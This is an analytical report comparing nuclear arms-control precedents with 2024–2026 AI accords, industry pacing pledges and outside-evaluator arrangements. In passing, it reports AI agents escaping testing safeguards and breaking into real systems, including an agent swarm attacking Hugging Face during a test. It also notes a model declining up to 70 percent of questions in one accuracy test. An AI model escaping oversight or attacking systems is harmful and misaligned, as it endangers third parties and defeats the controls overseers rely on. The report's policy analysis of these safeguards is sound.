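Trump had hoped for talks on reducing nuclear arsenals when he met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The nuclear part of their joint text, printed in the Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), is two sentences long. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

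They did not agree to limit or reduce any weapons, or to negotiate a treaty that would. They set no date or agenda for the dialogue. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The sentence about nuclear war also dates back to at least 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used it. The leaders of all five countries in the table above repeated it in January 2022. This earlier five-country statement, published by the Russian news agency TASS (2022), was more specific. The five reaffirmed their legal duty to negotiate towards disarmament and said they were not aiming their weapons at each other or any other state.

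The grouping in Shenzhen was new. China had discussed nuclear risks with the United States alone in 2023 and in talks among the five powers, but it had resisted arms talks with just Washington and Moscow. The Lebanese news site Lebanon24 (2026), relaying an analysis by Responsible Statecraft, reports that Xi also suggested mechanisms for communicating during a crisis, though the declaration did not create any.

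China's behaviour mostly fits the idea that the type of agreement matters, since it refuses arms limits but will discuss ways to avoid misunderstandings. However, it has rejected calls for new agreements on warning other countries before missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. Still, it already has such an agreement with Russia, and it voluntarily warned the United States before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

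European analysts asked for Europe to be involved in the dialogue rather than opposing it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *After Putin’s photo op, Europe must rejoin great-power diplomacy* advises European governments to insist on taking part in any discussion that affects European security. Britain and France could also help, without giving up any weapons, by joining practical measures such as launch warnings, which they already give voluntarily under an international code of conduct.

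### Hotlines, accident warnings and rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet leaders sometimes waited many hours for each other's messages to arrive and be translated. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when Washington told Moscow that American planes near the Egyptian coast were going to help a damaged US ship and were not joining the fighting.

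France agreed on its own line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain followed in 1967. Both wanted their own contact partly for safety and partly for status, since Charles de Gaulle in particular did not want France to depend on Washington. Neither asked to join the American line, and their lines did not make it less useful. India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, and China and the United States have since set up lines too.

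Other nuclear states also copied the superpowers' agreement of 30 September 1971 on nuclear accidents. Each superpower promised to guard its weapons against accidental or unauthorised use and to tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. They also promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects in circumstances that could create a risk of nuclear war. France signed a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1976, and Britain did so in 1977. India and Pakistan signed one on nuclear weapons accidents in 2007.

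The most copied of these agreements was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972. American and Soviet warships and aircraft had often followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The agreement required both countries' forces to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks. Officers from both navies meet every year to discuss complaints. The agreement does not restrict the number of ships or where they can sail on the high seas.

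Moscow later made at least eleven similar agreements.

| Year | Countries that signed with the Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Britain |
| 1988 | West Germany |
| 1989 | France, Canada, Italy |
| 1990 | Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| 1991 | Greece |
| 1993 | Japan |
| 1994 | South Korea |

The later texts follow the American one closely, often clause by clause, which is better evidence of influence than the number of agreements. But the first copy came fourteen years later, and most of the others were signed while Gorbachev was improving relations with the West. The precedent seems to have given governments a text they could use quickly once they wanted an agreement, rather than a reason to want one. In 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of China and the United States, adopted a non-binding code for unplanned encounters that covers many of the same subjects.

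All these copies were separate agreements, so no newcomer received a veto over the original, and no party had to improve its terms for an earlier partner. But the separate lines could leave gaps. In January 1995, Russian radar crews briefly treated a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the warning never reached the crews.

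### Limits that lasted and lines that failed

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best counterexample to the claim that outsiders strain limits. In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to sign, and China called the treaty a fraud that would preserve the other powers' nuclear monopoly. The two countries conducted more than 60 atmospheric tests between them after that, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

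None of the three founders withdrew, and more than 100 countries signed within months. The founders lost little by keeping their promise, because they could still test underground, and did so hundreds of times. They were also far ahead of France and China. Each test they moved underground reduced radioactive fallout, even if others kept testing in the atmosphere. In terms of the earlier example, C's tests did A very little harm, and A had another way to respond.

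The treaty may even have helped outsiders pressure other outsiders. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over fallout from its Pacific tests, and the next year France announced that it would move its tests underground. France was not legally bound by the treaty, which it had never accepted, but it had become one of only two countries still testing in the atmosphere.

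An arms limit between two countries can last for decades before outsiders help to end it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences. It lasted nearly 30 years because, for most of that time, no outsider had enough missiles to change American plans. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He mainly cited the danger from terrorists and hostile states that might acquire long-range missiles, and did not claim that Russia had broken the treaty.

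Agreements to communicate have also caused resentment. In June 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to consult urgently if relations between them, or with another country, seemed to risk nuclear war. Some French and other European officials saw this as a step towards joint rule by the superpowers, because the two governments might discuss a European crisis without Europeans. The agreement promised consultation about other countries' conflicts, which is probably why outsiders objected to it and not to the hotline.

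Hotlines fail more often because one party won't talk. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Two months later, North Korea stopped answering its lines to South Korea. Some Chinese experts argue that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China, so refusing to answer may be deliberate.

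These quarrels sometimes involve an outsider. China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In July 2024, it broke off the nuclear consultations because of American arms sales to the island. Taiwan had not asked to join the talks or to end them. Beijing was punishing Washington, and a channel is convenient to suspend because a government can restore it in a day, while replacing a destroyed missile takes much longer.

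The type of agreement therefore explains a lot, but how much an outsider's behaviour changes what the parties gain explains more. The atmospheric test ban limited weapons testing and survived because outsiders could do little to undermine it. Most limits on AI training would be closer to the naval and missile limits, except that a third developer could catch up faster than a country could build battleships or missile silos. The parties might therefore have only months before an outsider undermined their agreement, compared with decades for the founders of the arms treaties.

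An AI accord could resemble the test ban if it prohibited one dangerous practice but let the parties get most of the benefit another way. For example, two governments might forbid developers to test models' hacking skills on the open internet but allow the same tests on isolated networks. A country would gain little by ignoring the rule, and the two governments would still have removed their own share of the danger. The AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing is more like a hotline, so it is threatened more by one side refusing to answer than by a third country staying out.

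## How other governments have responded to AI accords between states

Most AI accords between governments so far involve exchanging information, so the history of hotlines suggests that other governments will copy them rather than attack them. That is roughly what has happened, as other governments have made their own arrangements and said little in public about the accords between the leading powers. But the latest accords are only weeks or months old, and the parties have published so little about them that other governments know of few terms they could ask for.

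### A testing agreement that was meant to spread

On 1 April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on testing advanced AI models. Their new AI safety institutes planned to develop common testing methods, exchange staff and information, and run at least one joint test. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them.

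When the United States and the United Kingdom signed their AI safety agreement in April 2024, they said they would seek similar partnerships with other countries. Seven weeks later, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union declared that they wanted their AI safety institutes to work together. An international network of institutes began work in San Francisco that November, and its first members were the EU and nine countries, including Kenya.

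This is the optimists' best AI example, because a two-party accord became a wider one within eight months, but the memorandum may not have been the cause. Britain had hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Japan had set up its own institute before the memorandum. The network also required so little of its members that governments had hardly any reason to stay out. No country had to test a model before its release or stop a company from selling one.

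The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Trump administration had already renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, so the network's new name probably reflects a change of policy by one of its founders, not a demand from an outsider.

### The promise about nuclear weapons

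American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and complained about American restrictions on its technology, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The two sides held no second round before President Joe Biden left office.

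Biden and Xi reached one understanding themselves when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their published accounts of the meeting, but they did not define human control or say how either country could check the other.

The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match it, and China did so at the meeting six months later.

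The order of events fits the claim that precedents spread, but Downs and colleagues' test for depth counts against it. There is no public evidence that China had planned to let a computer launch its nuclear weapons, so its promise not to do so may not have changed its plans. Russia had not made the same promise by then, though it could have followed the same precedent.

Other governments did not try to join the Lima understanding. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly, where every country has a vote, adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution came a year after Lima, and governments had been discussing military AI at the United Nations for much longer, so it is hard to call it a response to the understanding.

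### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed an AI dialogue in New York on 20 September 2026, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said American export controls were not part of the AI discussion.

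The two governments then announced the results separately. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the outcome the next day in *Urgent* (2026). The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
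|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two countries "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Warning channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

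The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua used "AI" throughout, as Bessent had on 20 September when he called the planned talks the "US-China AI dialogue". Trump told reporters that he prefers the new term because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He seems to mean the same technology, so the channel probably has the same scope under either name.

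Both accounts leave out more important details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent had spoken of national security incidents, but neither account limits the channel to those. If an American model accidentally shut down hospitals in Chengdu, that would clearly be an AI incident, but Washington could say that it did not threaten China's national security and send no warning.

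Trump also made clear that he wanted to share as little as possible. Before the summit, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, he told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and that "I'm not looking to open it up", CBS News reported. Another government that asked for the same terms as China would therefore be asking for very little.

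### What Bessent announced in November

Bessent described the dialogue more fully in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither of the September accounts had mentioned testing. He also expected them to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. The Straits Times reported that the upcoming Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

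He was describing what American officials hoped to discuss, not terms that China had accepted. In an exchange of testing methods, the two governments might share detailed tests for dangerous abilities, or they might describe in general terms how their laboratories work. Other countries would gain a lot from seeing the detailed tests but almost nothing from the general descriptions.

Ten days later, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview. He described it in three ways:

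- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* both quote these remarks. The first version is much broader than the other two. An automatic air-defence gun that shot down a drone before any soldier could react would break a rule about "any military decisions", but probably not one about major operations.

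Even the narrower versions could mean either that a general approves an operation once and lets software choose the targets, or that an officer must confirm each strike. A Czech news report, volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that American officials have not said which they mean. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

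The published Chinese accounts do not confirm the military part. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech report says the Chinese Foreign Ministry used similar words in its account and named no limits on military systems. But Beijing does not appear to have denied Bessent's version. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and the White House did not answer Frudd's request for more detail before publication.

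Another government could quote the Lima promise from both sides' accounts, but it could cite only Bessent's interview for the Shenzhen understanding. Beijing could therefore reply that Xi had been speaking about AI in general.

### The declaration of 21 September

While American and Chinese officials were preparing for the Washington summit, leaders of other countries issued a declaration of their own. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre started it. The full text and the original list of signatories appear in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders warned that advanced AI models posed serious risks and asked for three things:

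- Companies should have their models tested before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring countries together when AI passed certain capability thresholds.

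The 22 names on the list represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| European Union | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain |
| Rest of Europe | Iceland, Moldova, Norway |
| Asia and the Middle East | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
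| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Elsewhere | Australia, Canada |

The declaration is open to other leaders, but there is no clear record of anyone joining later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September. One more country may have signed overnight, or the count may be a mistake, because the original list has 21 national leaders if both Finnish signatories are included.

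The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not initially sign the declaration calling for global AI regulation, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). France still had not signed three days later, but ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that some of the missing governments might prefer to lead their own initiatives. Britain wanted to develop safety standards through the G20, which it will chair in 2027, and France had called a UN Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September.

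The declaration's signatories wanted an institution open to every country. Defenders of consent would approve of that aim, but the declaration is not an objection to a two-party accord. Its signatories did not criticise one or mention the US-China talks, and they did not ask for a place in the talks, for the same warnings, or for the two governments to stop.

Some Europeans thought even the declaration was the wrong priority. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that the EU and the American government could already act by enforcing their existing laws and threatening company heads with prison. He was commenting on the declaration, not on the talks between Washington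 and Beijing.

### Whether the declaration answered the US-China talks

The dates make it tempting to treat the declaration as a reply to the two superpowers.

- **By 19 September:** the planned talks were public. The Korea Times' *US Treasury's Bessent to discuss AI, rare earths with China's He* (2026) reported that Bessent expected to discuss AI with He that weekend.
- **20 September:** Bessent announced after the talks that the two sides would set up a dialogue.
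- **21 September:** Stubb, Støre and the other leaders published their declaration.
- **25 and 26 September:** Washington and Beijing announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

The declaration came out four days before the final accord, so it cannot have been a reply to that accord. It is also very unlikely to have been a reply to the talks of 20 September, because two governments would have had to write the text and collect 22 signatures overnight. The organisers could have known earlier that AI would be on the agenda in Washington, and that may have affected when they published. But the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders was about to begin in New York, which is enough to explain why they chose that week.

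Støre said the organisers also acted because people at AI companies had voiced concern about increasingly capable systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The declaration refers to AI systems that had recently escaped testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and so need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

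One sentence in the declaration might refer to the planned US-China dialogue. In it, the leaders welcomed "recently launched initiatives" to manage the risks of frontier technologies, without naming any. If they did mean the dialogue, they were welcoming it. The declaration was therefore probably not a reaction to the US-China accord, and the claim that it was a protest against the accord has even less support.

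### A second coalition, in Paris

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and AI companies on 9 November. The resulting Paris Call went further than the September declaration because companies signed it alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, together with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Of the six governments, only France had not signed the September declaration.

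ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting. The United States, Britain and Japan are not among the listed signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

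Some of what the signatories promised resembles the US-China dialogue:

| Subject | US-China dialogue | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | A common framework, with non-sensitive results in a public repository |
| Incidents | A channel between two governments | Stronger early warning and notification among the signatories, and a study of a dedicated international mechanism |
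| New members | No published procedure | Open to further signatories |

The developers also promised to let qualified outside experts examine their models and to build in ways of shutting them down. But Libnanews noted that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. The wording was also unsettled on the first day. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas needing urgent results, but the Canadian copy leaves it out.

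The Paris signatories listed earlier efforts that had prepared the way, including the September declaration and the Security Council meeting, but not the US-China dialogue. They may have thought it too recent or not wanted to endorse a private arrangement between two powers. Either way, they did not present their work as a copy of the dialogue. Unlike the governments that copied the superpowers' hotline, they were working on a multilateral effort from the outset.

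The Paris Call also shows how outsiders can influence AI safety without negotiating with Washington. France could not make the American government sign, but two of the leading American developers signed. Governments that wanted a superpower's missile data could not go to companies instead, because only the superpower had it.

### Who has asked to join

By early December, no government was known to have formally asked to join the US-China incident channel or to have a matching one with either country. A private request would not be visible, and a government might sensibly wait until it knew what the channel did.

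A country that applied to join the dialogue would also face the objection that it is not one of the two leading AI powers. Bessent defended the channel as a way to get more transparency between "the number one and the number two AI powers in the world", according to The Business Times. After Shenzhen, Trump suggested that no other country was close to those two. France or India could reply that an incident may hurt countries with no leading developers, but that argument would support a right to be warned better than it would support a seat in the dialogue.

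Requests to take part have come mainly from commentators. García Herrero's complaint that Europe has no place at the AI table comes close to a demand to join, but she was writing as an economist, not for a government. In India, DT Next's criticism of the Shenzhen meeting was not about AI, and Rediff only reported the military understanding, so neither suggests that the Indian government wants to take part.

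Private companies have also asked for a wider system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that governments should begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed a system for reporting AI incidents with significant effects on global security, according to ChannelNews. The agreements he described would be limited in subject but would include every member, so no government would be left outside them.

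### The dispute over access to American models

An earlier dispute, over foreign access to American AI models, came closer to a demand for equal terms. It arose in June 2026, the month the G7 leaders met in Évian, France. There was talk at the summit of giving access to "trusted partners", and the leaders also held discussions with the heads of AI companies.

Access can be given to one country and withheld from another, which makes it a natural subject for such demands. Suppose American developers let British banks use a model that finds weaknesses in their software but refuse German banks. Criminals might then concentrate on Germany, and its government would have good reason to ask for the same access, without asking to help run anything.

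But the dispute was about what the United States and its companies would supply to foreigners, which makes it more like the nuclear supply cases than like an argument about the US-China channel. It was not a precedent effect of a safety accord. None of the accords described above promises any country access to a model, so a government could not cite one to claim the terms its neighbour had received.

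A lot would depend on how Washington defined a trusted partner. If a country could qualify by protecting models from theft and prosecuting misuse, the arrangement would work like conditional most-favoured-nation treatment, and Washington could at least give reasons for a refusal. If Washington simply chose the countries it favoured, every country left out could complain as Pakistan did about India's nuclear waiver.

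Some of the concern about access reappeared in the September declaration. The signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and asked that every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. However, they were asking on behalf of all countries, not for something a particular country had already obtained.

### Whether any outsider has changed an accord

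The four types of reaction defined at the start fit the AI record only loosely.

| Reaction | Nearest type | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes in other countries joined a network with Britain and the United States in 2024 | Demand to join | Partly, but the founders had said they wanted partners |
| Governments discussed "trusted partner" access in June 2026 | Equal-terms demand | Fairly well, except that nobody was claiming the terms of a safety accord |
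| Leaders of 20 countries issued the September declaration | None | They asked for a new institution |
| Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call | None | They made a parallel arrangement |
| European commentators complained of exclusion | Demand to join | Well, but they did not speak for governments |

Nobody appears to have demanded that states outside an accord accept its terms. Such a demand would most likely concern the Shenzhen understanding, because a commander who has to wait for human approval might lose time against an enemy whose weapons can be used without it. Washington or Beijing could say, for example, that it would keep its promise only if Russia made the same one.

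There is also no public evidence that an outsider has changed the terms of an AI accord. The September declaration asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, which is the purpose of the US-China channel. But Bessent had announced the American proposal for a warning system the day before the declaration appeared. Xi's remark at the White House that AI must always remain "under human control" closely resembles the declaration's wording, but China had already used the phrase in its own AI governance proposals in October 2023.

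The exchange of testing methods is a better candidate. Neither account of the September summit mentioned it. On 9 November, Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, where independent testing was one of the main subjects, and the next day he said in a speech that he expected to discuss testing with China. But the speech was probably not a response to the Paris meeting, since it had to be prepared in advance and concerned a matter that needed Beijing's cooperation. The September declaration had also asked for testing and had more time to have an influence, but many scientists and several of the companies had asked for it too.

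The United States has not given other governments what they asked for on an international institution. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. In September, he had chosen a voluntary accord with six American companies over mandatory testing. Yet on the Shenzhen trip he also told a television reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. He was evidently more willing to discuss rules with his main competitor than to accept them from a group of 20 countries, much as the realists would expect.

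## What happened when AI developers made commitments to each other

The leaders of several AI companies have gone further than governments in one respect, by saying publicly that the whole industry should slow down. Rivals have been fairly quick to copy promises about testing and outside scrutiny but much slower to copy promises that would delay their work, as one would expect from the history of arms limits and hotlines.

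### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. In one OpenAI test of factual accuracy, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

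The exchange didn't limit what either company could build or release. Any other developer could have arranged a similar exchange with one willing partner, but none appears to have done so. One reason may be that independent testers and government institutes already provided much of the benefit without revealing a model's weaknesses to a competitor.

Information sharing spread further. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025, the members announced an agreement to share safety information, though *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of how it works are public. The forum is the clearest example of developers joining an existing arrangement, and it required little of them.

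In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had also proposed a much more demanding scheme. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the other developers, which would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions. No group of leading developers adopted the scheme.

### The pledge that OpenAI matched

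On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
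2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other leading developers. This resembles a demand to bind outsiders, but Anthropic's own commitment did not depend on whether governments acted.

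OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, almost immediately agreed that the industry should pace itself and matched the pledge to admit evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but Hassabis does not appear to have promised evaluators. Meta's leaders did not endorse the essay in the first two days.

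OpenAI's promise is good evidence of a precedent effect because it came soon after Anthropic's and used nearly the same terms, but both companies were already moving in this direction. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that 1,224 employees of leading developers signed a letter in July calling for the ability to pace AI development, and that both companies endorsed it. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Altman may therefore have known roughly what was coming.

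In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) describes how hiring can spread practices between competitors. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. If so, competition for staff has some of the effect of the tariff in Nordhaus's club, since a company that stays out loses people it wanted to hire. Amodei gives no figures, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic does.

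The third step needed the American and Chinese governments, and neither had asked for it. Alberto reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The newspaper was objecting to having an accord at all, before one existed. Amodei had given critics in Beijing some grounds for this objection, because he wanted to slow AI while keeping the American lead.

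He also compared a possible limit on self-improving AI to SALT, the American and Soviet arms talks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering routine questions. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem among companies that admit them, but they could not give Anthropic any information about a developer that kept them out.

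### One text for six companies

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
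- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

More companies joined the text than Amodei's pledge, partly because the text required less. A company could keep the third promise by having an auditor visit once a year and read what the company provides, whereas an embedded evaluator works in the building and can question staff. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow agreement, although it may have required real changes at companies that had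 no outside reviewers.

Several guests at the White House did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su, two Palantir executives and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The missing signatures are hard to interpret. Microsoft accepted similar duties six weeks later by signing the Paris Call. No more companies appear to have signed the Accord by early December.

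The signatories also considered companies outside the agreement. The wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" and states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A company that did not sign in 2026 could therefore later be bound by rules that six competitors drafted.

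### What the companies had done by December

| Company | What it promised | What it had done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; the Accord | Admitted six evaluators; delayed its next model; adopted a 14-day waiting period |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators; the Accord | Began to let evaluators in, with limits; proposed limits on superintelligence |
| Google | The Accord | Kept releasing new models |
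| Meta, xAI, Nvidia | The Accord | No comparable step made public |

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

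Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* says METR was the only evaluator at the top level when Anthropic announced the system.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In December, thezvi praised both companies for letting evaluators in but concluded that neither had delivered the full employee-like access it promised. The pledge spread to one competitor, and then both companies narrowed it to protect their trade secrets. Outsiders did not demand the weaker terms, though the risk that competitors could use a leaked secret helps explain them.

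An earlier METR project shows what outside access can reveal and how little Amodei's essay had slowed his own company by then. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI itself was a large part of the reason. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's data covered mid-August to late October, which included only the first weeks after the essay. Anthropic also removed a lot of detail. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this made the work harder to check, but that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

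On 30 November, Anthropic made its first commitment that required a sacrifice. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is less substantial compared with METR's estimate. A company that progressed twice as fast as the year before but stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 77 percent more progress than in the earlier year.

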